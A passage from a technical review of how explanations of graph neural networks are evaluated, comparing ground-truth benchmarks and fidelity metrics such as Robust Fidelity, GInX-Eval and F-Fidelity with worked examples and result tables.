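The dataset called charlie is an example. Its pattern for class 0 is a single type of atom, while its pattern for class 1 takes three rounds of message passing to compute. The GNN that Fontanesi and colleagues selected has only one round, so it cannot have detected the class 1 pattern, yet it classified every test molecule correctly. It could do this by detecting the class 0 atom and predicting class 1 whenever that atom was absent.

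The explanation scores fit this account. Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 1.00 on class 0 but only 0.41 on class 1. The ground truth for class 1 describes something this model could not compute, so the low score does not show that the explainer failed. This is another case of the default-class pitfall, which can affect every dataset with two patterns because a model needs only one of them to separate the classes.

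Fontanesi and colleagues tested four explainers on one type of GNN, a GIN. CAM was best on 13 of the 15 datasets and significantly better than the others overall. The ranks of integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and the simple gradient method did not differ significantly from those of random scores. However, the statistical test is cautious, because it compares average ranks across all the methods at once, and integrated gradients had a higher average than random scores on 14 of the 15 datasets. The gradient method was often much worse than random, with an AUROC of 0.02 on one dataset, where it consistently ranked the pattern's atoms last.

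The same experiment supports using large collections. Fontanesi and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least seven datasets to show at the 1 percent level that the explainers' ranking was not random. GraphXAI has four molecular datasets with ground truth, and many papers use fewer. Seven may be too few, because the calculation assumes the datasets are independent, but six of the 15 come from two sources, NCI1 and NCI109.

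### Has either become a standard?

GraphXAI's scores have been adopted more than its graphs, and most of the original problem remains when papers apply the same formula to different graphs. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for GNNs, includes GEF under the name "unfaithfulness", and its *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.faithfulness* credits the GraphXAI paper. *BetaExplainer* (2024) also uses GEF, and adopts the Jaccard index for most of its datasets to match ShapeGGen. *QGShap* (2025) reports GEA by name, but on BA-2Motifs and a dataset called Bridge.

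Other groups have continued to build their own benchmarks. Proszewska and colleagues object that synthetic graphs, including ShapeGGen's, lack the complexity and noise of real data, and that GraphXAI's molecular tasks cannot test cases where the correct explanation is empty. OpenGraphXAI is newer, and there is little sign yet of other groups using it. In May 2026 Proszewska and Siddharth wrote that the field still lacked a comprehensive framework for evaluating explanations. A month later, in the doctoral thesis *Explainability in Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi (2026) also named the lack of standard evaluation protocols and challenging benchmarks as an obstacle to progress.

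Some of this is ordinary fragmentation, but researchers also disagree about what a benchmark needs. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that without a ground truth, benchmarks become "advertisement space rather than an objective standard for comparison". It suggests judging explanations by how well they serve a stated purpose, which would provide a kind of ground truth. Nerini and colleagues measure explanations against the model's own behaviour rather than planted answers, because the model may have learned different patterns. Researchers who share their view have little use for the ground truth in either collection, however many datasets it covers.

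## Fidelity: removing the explanation, or keeping it alone

When a dataset has no planted answer, researchers usually test an explanation by removing it from the graph, or keeping it alone, and running the model again, as *BAGEL* did with movie reviews. The resulting scores, called fidelity, work on any graph. A serious weakness is that a large explanation tends to score well whether or not it is good. Deletion can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data.

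### From one score to two

Pope and colleagues introduced fidelity as a metric for GNN explanations in 2019, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They had adapted several explainers from image recognition. According to Li and colleagues, Pope's team compared them on fidelity, sparsity and contrastivity (how much the explanations of different classes differ), and found GradCAM the most suitable for graphs of moderate size.

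Their fidelity score covered only the removal of the explanation. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues call it Fidelity+ and set beside it Fidelity−, which covers the opposite test. If p is the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full graph, then for one graph:

Fid+ = p(full graph) − p(graph without the explanation)

Fid− = p(full graph) − p(explanation alone)

Fid+ and Fid− are both averaged over many graphs. A high Fid+ means that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− means that it is sufficient.

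Fidelity also has accuracy versions, which use only the predicted class. Yuan's version is the model's accuracy on the original graphs minus its accuracy on the altered ones. This can hide large effects. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly, and removing the explanations turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy is still 80 percent, so Fid+ is 0. *GraphFramEx* averages the absolute change across nodes, which gives 0.20. It also has a version that ignores the true labels and counts how often the predicted class changes.

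The two tests can disagree badly. Yuan and colleagues compared explainers at a sparsity of 0.7, meaning that each explanation covered 30 percent of the graph. These are some of their results, in the probability version, for the movie-review graphs of Graph-SST2 and for BA-2Motifs:

| Explainer | Graph-SST2, Fid+ | Graph-SST2, Fid− | BA-2Motifs, Fid+ | BA-2Motifs, Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
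| SubgraphX | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| GradCAM | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| DeepLift | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer ranked first on Fid− but near the bottom on Fid+. Removing its explanations damaged the prediction far less than removing a random part of the graph, because the graph without them was almost enough for the prediction too.

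GNNExplainer's Fid+ on BA-2Motifs is 0.50, barely higher than the 0.49 from random choice. On Graph-SST2, its Fid+ of 0.10 is also barely above chance, although its Fid− is somewhat better than random.

Names and signs vary between papers, so the formula is a safer guide than the label. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) pairs Fid+ with necessity and Fid− with sufficiency, as above. But Li and colleagues call Fid+ plain "fidelity", and their "inverse fidelity" is the accuracy version of Fid− with its sign reversed, so a value of −0.27 means that accuracy fell by 27 percentage points. Sparsity can also be reversed. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* defines it as the average edge weight, so a higher value means that the explanation keeps more of the graph.

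### One explanation, five scores

Suppose a graph has 20 edges and an explainer marks four of them. The model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the whole graph, 0.30 without the four edges and 0.80 on the four edges alone.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | 0.90 − 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fid− | 0.90 − 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Sparsity | 1 − 4/20 | 0.80 |
| Characterization score | 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) | 0.72 |
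| Explanation confidence | 1 − 0.10/0.90 | 0.89 |

The characterization score comes from *GraphFramEx*. It is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

characterization score = 2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. If the model's probability had fallen only to 0.88 without the four edges, Fid+ would be 0.02 and the score would drop to 0.04, however well the four edges did alone. The score is therefore low for explanations that are sufficient but not necessary, but it is also low for a correct explanation when the graph contains a second copy of the same evidence.

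Users can also weight the two parts differently. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.characterization_score* gives each a weight of 0.5 by default. With a weight of 0.8 on sufficiency and 0.2 on necessity, the example scores 0.82, and with the weights swapped it scores 0.64. The score is therefore hard to interpret if a paper doesn't report the weights.

The choice between the probability and accuracy versions matters even more. With two classes, the fall from 0.90 to 0.30 changes the predicted class, but the fall to 0.80 does not. The accuracy version therefore gives a Fid+ of 1, a Fid− of 0 and a perfect characterization score of 1.0. If the probability had fallen to 0.51 instead of 0.30, both Fid+ and the characterization score would be 0. *GraphFramEx* reports the accuracy version on the grounds that it suits classification better. Averaging over many nodes smooths out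 some of these jumps.

Li and colleagues' explanation confidence uses only the second test. Unlike Fid−, it divides the change in probability by the original probability and ignores the direction of the change. If the four edges alone had raised the probability from 0.90 to 1.00, Fid− would be −0.10, which counts as better than a perfect match, while explanation confidence would still be 0.89. SubgraphX likewise has a negative Fid− on Graph-SST2 because its explanations made the model more confident on average than the full reviews did. Treating such an increase as a discrepancy seems right for someone who wants to know how the model reached its actual output.

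### Why the whole graph scores so well

An explainer that marks every edge gets a perfect Fid− of 0, because keeping only the explanation keeps the whole graph and the probability stays at 0.90. Explanation confidence is a perfect 1.0 for the same reason. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) use this extreme case in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* to argue that explanations should be tested for necessity as well as sufficiency.

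But adding necessity doesn't solve the problem. Fid+ measures how much the model's output changes when all the marked edges are removed together, and it doesn't penalize marking edges that do nothing. Suppose that removing all 20 edges in the example also leaves the model's output at 0.30. The whole graph then has a Fid+ of 0.60, a Fid− of 0 and a characterization score of 0.75, which is higher than the four-edge explanation's 0.72. Of the five scores in the example, only sparsity shows the problem, by falling from 0.80 to 0.

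*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* (2026) shows that this happens with real models as well. It compares self-explainable GNNs on the Mutagenicity molecules, where Fid− is the percentage of molecules whose predicted class changes when the model has only the weighted explanation. These are some of the results, averaged over repeated training runs:

| Model | Fid− (lower is better) | Average edge weight | AUROC against annotated groups |
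|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.37% | 89% | 0.92 |
| GAT, trained for self-consistency | 0.00% | 99.99% | 0.82 |
| The same, with a penalty on size | 0.61% | 10% | 0.98 |
| SMGNN | 1.72% | 21% | 0.98 |
| GSAT | 1.11% | 44% | 0.99 |

The second row is a nearly pure example of the whole-graph problem. In self-consistency training, a model learns to produce the same explanation again when given its own explanation as input. A model can do this by keeping everything, and this one did. Its Fid− is perfect, but its agreement with the annotated chemical groups is the worst in the table. Adding a size penalty to the training shrank the explanations to a tenth of the graph and made them agree much better with the annotations, but Fid− got slightly worse.

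The differences in Fid− are all under two percentage points and vary between training runs, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing among the other four rows. The paper is also not a neutral source, because the method it proposes works by lowering edge weights. On Mutagenicity, that method raised GAT's agreement with the annotations from 0.92 to 0.93 but also raised Fid− from 0.37 to 1.22 percent. On Benzene, it improved both scores. The bias towards redundant explanations is therefore real, but it doesn't always outweigh the benefit of removing irrelevant edges.

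### Holding the size fixed

One remedy is to compare explanations of the same size. Yuan and colleagues recommend fixing a percentage of the graph and comparing Fid+ or Fid− at that sparsity. This works well enough for comparing two explainers on one graph, but, as Li and colleagues point out, it is much less fair across nodes whose neighbourhoods differ in size.

Suppose a model recognises a house with six edges, and sparsity is set at 0.80. If a node has ten edges within the model's reach, the explanation can contain only two of them. Even a perfect explainer cannot return the whole house, so its Fid− will probably be poor. If another node has 200 edges within reach, the explanation can contain the house and 34 irrelevant edges, so even a mediocre explainer could do well. An average over both nodes reflects the size of their neighbourhoods much more than the quality of the explainer.

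*GraphFramEx* instead keeps a fixed number of edges, the top k. It argues that people can take in only a limited number of edges, however large the graph is. A threshold on the edge scores would be worse, because some explainers give nearly every edge a high score and others score even their best edges below 0.5.

Fixing the number of edges in an explanation is also unfair, because datasets differ in density. Cora has about two edges per node, while Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, has about 42. Ten edges may be most of what the model can use around a node in Cora, which nearly guarantees a good Fid−, but only a tiny fraction of what it can use in Squirrel.

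Li and colleagues' procedure instead fixes the explanation confidence (at ten levels from 0.50 to 0.95) and measures the sparsity that each explanation can reach. This compares explanations that reproduce the prediction equally well, but because sparsity is a proportion, it still depends on neighbourhood size. The same six-edge house has a sparsity of 0.97 among 200 edges and 0.40 among ten.

GraphMASK did best on the three citation networks tested. It decides separately for each round of message passing which edges the model can do without. GNNExplainer did much worse on GCNII, a deep GNN with up to 64 layers, than on shallow models. The older scores mostly agreed that GraphMASK was best, but not always. For a graph attention network on Cora, GNNExplainer had a Fid+ of 0.45 and GraphMASK only 0.23. Keeping only the explanation lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points with GNNExplainer and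 by one with GraphMASK. GNNExplainer had found edges that the model needed, but not enough of them to reproduce the model's predictions.

### GraphFramEx: twelve explainers on synthetic and real graphs

*GraphFramEx* was an attempt to apply these scores under one protocol, for node classification only. It trained a GNN on each of five synthetic datasets of the BA-Shapes kind and ten real ones, selected 100 test nodes to explain, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The real datasets include citation networks, Wikipedia and Facebook pages, film actors and the websites of university departments.

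The protocol asks users to make three choices before scoring anything:

- **Phenomenon or model.** A user may want to know why a node has its true label, or why the model gave it the label it did. These differ whenever the model is wrong.
- **Soft or hard.** The explanation can keep its edge weights, or every selected edge can count fully.
- **How to cut.** The options are a percentage, a threshold or the top k edges. The experiments use the top k.

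The first two choices give four settings, and the main ranking averages the characterization score over all of them for explanations of ten edges.

Three of the twelve methods never use the model. One is random, one gives higher scores to edges close to the node being explained, and the third is personalised PageRank. PageRank scores nodes by how often a walker would visit them if it started at the node being explained, followed random edges and regularly jumped back to the start. If the starting node belongs to a house that is connected to the rest of the graph by a single edge, the walker will spend much of the time inside the house.

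On the synthetic datasets, where the known answers lie this close to the node, *GraphFramEx* found that personalised PageRank performed best. On the real graphs, Saliency, a simple gradient method, had the highest overall characterization score and was also the fastest. Methods based on gradients or features generally did better than those based on perturbation, though no method was best on every criterion. The different ranking on real graphs makes sense if the useful evidence there isn't always closest to the node, because gradients, unlike PageRank, carry some information about what the model responds to.

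The result is hard to reconcile with Yuan's benchmark, where SubgraphX, a perturbation-based method, had the best Fid+ on almost every dataset. *GraphFramEx* points out that Yuan and colleagues left out PageRank and the simple gradient methods. They also worked mostly with whole-graph predictions and cut by percentage. Given these differences, neither ranking refutes the other. I would also be wary of the average, because it weights Cornell, a network of 183 web pages, the same as Facebook, which has 22,470.

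The last test used transactions from eBay, whose staff co-wrote the paper. The graph has 288,853 nodes, of which 207,749 are transactions. The rest are buyer accounts, payment tokens, email addresses, IP addresses and shipping addresses, which transactions can share. An edge joins a transaction to each of these it used, so two purchases sent to the same address are two steps apart. Only 1.48 percent of the transactions are fraudulent, and the task is to explain those.

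This data has no planted answer, but the company's experience suggests some of what to expect. Features describing the user usually contribute more than others, and among the shared items a payment token is usually the strongest sign that fraud is spreading. A purchase made with a token from an earlier fraud is suspicious, and so is a sudden change in a user's behaviour, which may mean somebody has taken over the account.

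Fidelity could be misleading in this setting. *GraphFramEx* concentrates on edges, but each transaction also has 114 features of its own, and some of them summarise its neighbours. Deleting the edge to a suspicious email account would leave a summary of that account in the transaction's features. The model might then still predict fraud, which would make Fid+ low even if the edge pointed to the right evidence. A fairer test would delete the corresponding features along with the edge.

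### Do the scores agree with known answers?

If fidelity ranked explainers in the same order as ground truth does, researchers could use it with more confidence where no ground truth exists. Tan and colleagues checked whether the two rankings agree when they introduced CF², an explainer trained to find subgraphs that are both necessary and sufficient.

They score necessity as the percentage of explanations whose removal changes the predicted class, and sufficiency as the percentage that preserve the class on their own. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is the same as the characterization score. They rank four explainers by this score and by F1 against the known answer on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules called Mutag0.

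The two rankings were identical on all three datasets (Kendall's tau = 1.00). When Tan and colleagues replaced F1 with accuracy over all edges, tau was 1.00 on Tree-Cycles and 0.66 on the other two. With four explainers, a tau of 0.66 means that one pair changed places.

Four explainers can be ranked in 24 possible orders, so two unrelated scores would rank them identically on one dataset about 4 percent of the time. Agreement on three datasets is much less likely to be luck, but the three are not independent tests, because each uses the same four explainers and CF² comes first by both scores every time. CF² is trained directly for necessity and sufficiency, so its high fidelity is expected. Without it, the remaining three explainers have only six possible orders, which makes chance agreement more likely.

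The separate scores are more revealing than the combined one. All values here are percentages:

| Explainer | BA-Shapes: F1 | Necessity | Sufficiency | Mutag0: F1 | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 67 | 77 | 68 | 73 | 97 | 100 |
| Gem | 64 | 61 | 52 | 55 | 83 | 76 |
| GNNExplainer | 60 | 72 | 46 | 69 | 72 | 97 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 57 | 75 | 41 | 47 | 96 | 7 |

Sufficiency alone puts the explainers in the same order as F1 on both datasets and on Tree-Cycles. Necessity ranks the three explainers other than CF² in exactly the reverse order of F1 on both datasets, and it can't rank any of them on Tree-Cycles because every explainer scores 100 percent. So the agreement that Tan and colleagues report comes from sufficiency, the half of the score on which the whole graph would get a perfect result.

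Size probably accounts for part of it. On Mutag0, the correct explanation is a benzene ring with a nitro group, which has nine bonds. CF-GNNExplainer's explanations had fewer than eight edges on average, while the others had about 15. An explanation with too few edges to cover all nine bonds will have low recall, which lowers F1, and will usually fail to reproduce the prediction. Necessity still has some use because it roughly follows precision, as Tan and colleagues expected. Removing a few crucial edges can break the pattern even if the explanation doesn't cover all of it.

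Necessity does better in a similar check of Yuan's results for five other explainers or settings on BA-Shapes. Ranking these by Fid+ or by Fid− gives the same order as ranking them by agreement with the houses, except that GNN-GI and PGExplainer swap places, so tau is 0.8 for both measures.

These datasets differ greatly from the ones where people would need the scores. Two of Tan's three have planted motifs. For the third, Tan and colleagues kept only molecules whose label fits the assumed explanation, which left 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic ones. The GNN was about 98 percent accurate on all three, so it had probably learned something close to the intended pattern. It was only 69 percent accurate on NCI1 and 71 percent on CiteSeer, where the same paper relies on fidelity because there is no known answer. Even when a dataset has a known answer, fidelity scores can disagree with it. In GraphXAI's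 Benzene results, the explainers that best matched the ring tended to be the least faithful.

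## When removal produces graphs the model has never seen

To compute a fidelity score, researchers remove parts of a graph and run the model on what remains. The training data may contain no graphs like this, so the model's output can be close to arbitrary. This is called the out-of-distribution problem, and it means a bad score may come from the unusual input rather than a bad explanation.

Suppose a GNN learned to detect houses from graphs with 20 to 30 edges. It answers "house" when this score is above zero:

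score = 3 (only if there is a house) + 0.1 × number of edges − 4

On graphs of the usual size, the model is always right, because its score is between 1 and 2 with a house and between −2 and −1 without one. But the six edges of the house alone score 3 + 0.6 − 4 = −0.4, so the model predicts "no house". If we count changed predictions, Fid− is 1, the worst possible value, even though the explanation is correct. An explainer that marked the 20 other edges of a 26-edge graph would get a perfect Fid+ of 1, because removing them leaves the same isolated house.

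These scores would mislead someone who wants to know how the model treats real inputs. One could defend them because the model does use the number of edges, but that part of the formula never changes a prediction on a graph of the usual size.

Real datasets have the same problem. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point to the MUTAG molecules, where the usual ground truth is a nitro group with only two edges, unlike any of the whole molecules used for training. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, plotted a GNN's internal representations and found that such fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones.

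Amara and colleagues also scored three artificial explainers. "Truth" ranks the edges of the known answer first, "Inverse" ranks them last, and "Random" ranks edges without regard to the answer. They used a version of sufficiency in which a perfect score is 1. Truth scored only about 0.5 on every dataset with a known answer except Benzene. Inverse scored highest on graphs made from images of handwritten zeros and ones, and Random scored highest on BA-2Motifs. They acknowledge that they couldn't tell from these results alone whether the models mishandled the cut-up graphs or had never used the known answer.

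### Filling the gaps with random values

When an explanation consists of node features, researchers usually set all the other features to zero. *Zorro* shows with a toy model why this is risky. The model adds up one number from each of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the total is at least zero. Setting every number to zero gives a total of zero, so the prediction is still class 1 and an empty explanation counts as sufficient.

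The paper's alternative, RDT-fidelity, takes its name from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much of a signal one can discard and still reconstruct it. The procedure keeps the features in the explanation, fills in the rest with values drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the dataset, and runs the model:

RDT-fidelity = share of random fillings that leave the predicted class unchanged

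Suppose each number in the toy model is equally likely to be any integer from −2 to 3. The empty explanation then has an RDT-fidelity of 0.76, and an explanation that keeps one node whose value is 3 has an RDT-fidelity of 0.95. Filling with zeros would have given both a perfect score.

These are some of the paper's results for a graph convolutional network on Cora, with 100 random fillings for each explanation:

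| Explanation | Prediction unchanged with zeros | RDT-fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Gradient | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Zorro | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Zorro's own explainer adds nodes and features until RDT-fidelity passes a threshold, so its first place is unsurprising. The comparison between GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer is more informative, because they tie when the gaps are filled with zeros, but PGM-Explainer's explanations preserve the model's predictions better when the gaps are filled with other values. Using zeros also makes the test easier to pass on some datasets than on others. On PubMed, another citation network, the empty explanation preserved half of one model's predictions.

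RDT-fidelity still measures the original model, but it needs 100 runs per explanation instead of one. It also only partly solves the out-of-distribution problem. Each random value comes from a real paper, but a paper whose words come from dozens of others may resemble nothing in the training data. The method leaves all the edges in place, so it can't test whether an edge matters. An explanation that keeps the whole input still gets a perfect score of 1.

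### Removing only a few edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues keep the altered graph close to the original. Their Robust Fidelity removes each edge of the explanation with a small probability, or each edge outside it with a small probability, and averages the results over many random copies:

Robust Fid+ = p(full graph) − average p(graph after removing about 10% of the explanation)

Robust Fid− = p(full graph) − average p(graph after removing about 10% of everything else)

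Both 10 percent figures are settings. Raising them to 100 percent gives back the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−.

The house detector shows what this changes. Its 26-edge graph has six house edges and 20 others, and we can assume that losing any house edge destroys the house. These are the shares of altered graphs on which the prediction changes, for three possible explanations of six edges each:

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid+ | Robust Fid− |
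|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole house | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Half the house and three other edges | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Six other edges | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Ordinary Fid− gives all three explanations the worst score, and ordinary Fid+ does not distinguish the first two. The robust versions rank all three correctly. The 0.47 is the probability that at least one of six edges disappears, 1 − 0.9⁶.

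Zheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which assumes that a trained model agrees with an ideal one with probability (1 / (d + 1))^δ, where d is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical one and δ describes how fragile the model is. With δ = 0.1, this probability is 90 percent when two edges differ and 74 percent when 20 do. Under further idealised conditions, they prove that the robust scores increase with the explainer's chance of finding the right motif.

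To test the scores, they damaged known explanations. They dropped between 0 and 90 percent of the motif's edges, added between 0 and 90 percent of the edges outside it, and measured the edit distance, which is the number of edge changes needed to get back to the motif. A good metric should get steadily worse as this distance grows. The rank correlation with edit distance should therefore be −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid−:

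| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
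| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In seven of the eight cases, the robust scores are almost perfect, while the ordinary ones are often close to useless. In the remaining case, a GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores rank the explanations in reverse order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this GIN generalises poorly. If so, it may not use the grid at all, and distance from the grid would be the wrong way to judge its explanations.

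Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation with the share of added edges held fixed, then averaged the results. The near-perfect correlations therefore show that the scores detect missing motif edges, but not that they penalise superfluous ones. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that Robust Fidelity, like ordinary fidelity, is biased towards large explanations.

Robust Fidelity has the advantage of not changing the model. It takes 50 runs per score in these experiments, which is little computation for a small GNN. But the changes it makes to the graph can be too small. If a model recognises a house from any four of its edges, removing 10 percent of them will rarely affect the prediction, and good and bad explanations will get similar scores.

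### Retraining the model after each removal

GInX-Eval, the procedure that Amara and colleagues propose, gets the model used to damaged graphs. It adapts a method from image recognition called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. The explainer ranks the edges of every graph in the training and test sets.
2. Researchers remove the top-ranked 10 percent of edges from every graph.
3. They continue training the model on the reduced training graphs (fine-tuning) and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
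4. They repeat this for 20 percent, 30 percent and so on.

If t is the share of edges removed, the score is

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top t and fine-tuning

A high score means that the model could not recover from the loss of those edges. A second score, EdgeRank, checks whether the explainer put the most informative edges first:

EdgeRank = sum over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8 of (1 − t) × (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t))

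If accuracy falls by 0.4 in the first step, by 0.1 in the second and not at all afterwards, EdgeRank is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.49. If the same falls come in the last two steps, EdgeRank is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14.

Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, a new dataset of 2,000 graphs that contain either houses or grids. They avoided the houses and five-node cycles used in BA-2Motifs because a house itself contains a five-node cycle. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for Truth, Random and Inverse alike, even though Inverse removes irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply for Truth after 10 percent of the edges were removed, started to fall for Random after 20 percent, and did not fall for Inverse. Much of the accuracy loss in the ordinary test therefore came from unfamiliar graphs.

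The results for real explainers contradict many earlier ones. GradCAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than random rankings, while GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer were among the best. Earlier, GNNExplainer had done poorly in Yuan's fidelity tests, and integrated gradients had done well on Sanchez-Lengeling's chemical rules.

I would not reject gradient-based methods because of this. On every dataset except Benzene, Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth did. Amara and colleagues explain that a random selection includes a few important edges, and losing those may be enough to break a pattern. That is plausible, but when random edges score about as well as the correct ones, scoring no better than random is weak evidence against a method.

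Fine-tuning also produces a different model. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned model was still 85 percent accurate after a random half of the edges were removed, compared with 91 percent on the intact molecules, because it had learned to classify molecules from the edges that remained. Suppose the original model relies on a nitro group and an explainer correctly marks it. Once the group is removed, the new model may learn to recognise mutagenic compounds by their fused rings, and the explainer will then get a low GInX score. The score measures whether the removed edges carry information that the fine-tuned model can't replace, not whether the original model used them.

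The same caution applies to an experiment in *Zorro* that kept the most important features instead of removing them. A GCN retrained on Cora with only the ten features that Zorro selected most often reached an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for all 1,433. The ten features are clearly informative about a paper's topic, but the original model could still have relied on others.

Removing edges can also leak information about the label, which a retrained model can use. Suppose an explainer marks the edges around the best-connected node (the hub) whenever the model predicts "toxic", and edges at the margin of the graph otherwise. Once the marked edges are removed, a missing hub indicates toxicity. The retrained model can learn this and stay accurate, so the explainer gets a low score no matter how important the hub was.

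The procedure is slow. One fine-tuning run took between 24 and 291 seconds, depending on the dataset and model, so ten levels of removal with five random seeds would take between 20 minutes and four hours for each explainer, not counting the time to explain every training graph. Amara and colleagues see the procedure as a way to check other metrics and to find out whether a dataset's supposed ground truth is informative, and do not recommend it for routine use. It is well suited to checking the ground truth, because that is a question about the data.

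### Fine-tuning once, with random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines fine-tuning with small random removals. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements removed at random. No explainer influences which elements are removed, so the removals don't reveal the label, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used for all explainers.

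They then calculate Robust Fidelity on this copy, with a cap that keeps the gaps as small as those in the fine-tuning. If the input has n elements and the explanation has s, the share removed from the explanation is

min(α, β × n / s)

where α is the share that Robust Fidelity would have removed. Suppose n = 100, s = 40, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Robust Fidelity would remove 20 elements, but F-Fidelity stops at ten, a share of 0.25. The same limit applies to the elements outside the explanation. Without it, removing a fixed share of a large explanation could still produce an unfamiliar input.

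To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made good explainers progressively worse by adding random changes, so they knew the right ranking in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics. Ordinary fidelity sometimes gave completely random explanations higher scores than ones that matched the known answer.

The method may also help in choosing the explanation size. Zheng and colleagues show that, for a faithful explainer, the score stays flat over certain ranges of size, and that the length of these ranges depends on how many elements matter. One could then estimate the right size from these lengths instead of guessing a cut-off, though this doesn't help much when nobody knows whether the explainer is faithful.

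F-Fidelity takes less computation than GInX-Eval and avoids the leak, but it also tests explanations on a substitute for the original model. Training on graphs with random parts removed rewards a model for using redundant evidence. A GNN that recognised houses only by their roofs might learn to use the square as well, because the roof is sometimes incomplete. If an explanation correctly marked the roof, the roof would then seem less necessary than it was for the original model. Researchers could check that both models give the same predictions on intact graphs, but the models could still be using different evidence.

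### Training new models on the explanations

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use unfamiliar graphs to test explanations. They argue that a pattern that causes a label should keep predicting it when other properties of the graphs change. If an explainer has found such a pattern, a new model that relies mainly on it should perform better on unfamiliar graphs.

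They divide a dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary GNN on one part. An explainer marks the top 30 percent of nodes in each graph, and the team finds the connected pattern that occurs most often among the marked nodes. They then train a new GNN with a penalty whenever nodes outside this pattern influence its output. Finally, they test both models on the other parts:

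EGS = (accuracy of guided model − accuracy of ordinary model) / accuracy of ordinary model × 100%

EGS stands for Explanation-Generalization Score. If guidance raises balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, from 0.80 to 0.84, EGS is 5 percent.

The experiment used two sets of molecules and two synthetic datasets made with ShapeGGen, the generator from GraphXAI. Together, these datasets gave 56 combinations of dataset, property and training part. Each combination had five training runs for every pairing of four types of GNN with ten kinds of guidance (none, the known answer, or one of eight explainers), for a total of 11,200 models.

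Guidance from the known answer helped. For graph attention networks, all 32 scores in the main table are positive, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58 percent. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues report the best result among the three unfamiliar parts. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent noise, the best of them would still be positive seven times out of eight. But the chance of getting 32 positive scores in a row would be only about 1 percent, so some of the benefit is probably real.

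EGS is less convincing as a way to rank explainers. On the synthetic dataset with triangles, many explainers scored zero. The most common pattern among their marked nodes was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Every node counted as important, so the penalty had nothing to act on and the "guided" model was an ordinary one. These zeros result from how the team turned scores into patterns, so they don't mean that the explainers were equally bad. The known answer can also get a bad score. On the fluoride–carbonyl molecules, using it made GINs worse in two of the four cases.

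If the original model relies on a shortcut, as the network of McCloskey and colleagues did, an explainer that reports the shortcut faithfully will score low on EGS, because the new model will concentrate on the shortcut and fail on unfamiliar molecules. EGS is not meant to measure the original model. It therefore tests roughly the same thing as agreement with a planted motif, but doesn't require knowing the motif. That could be useful to a chemist looking for the cause of toxicity, but much less so to someone auditing a model.

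### Two ways to remove an edge

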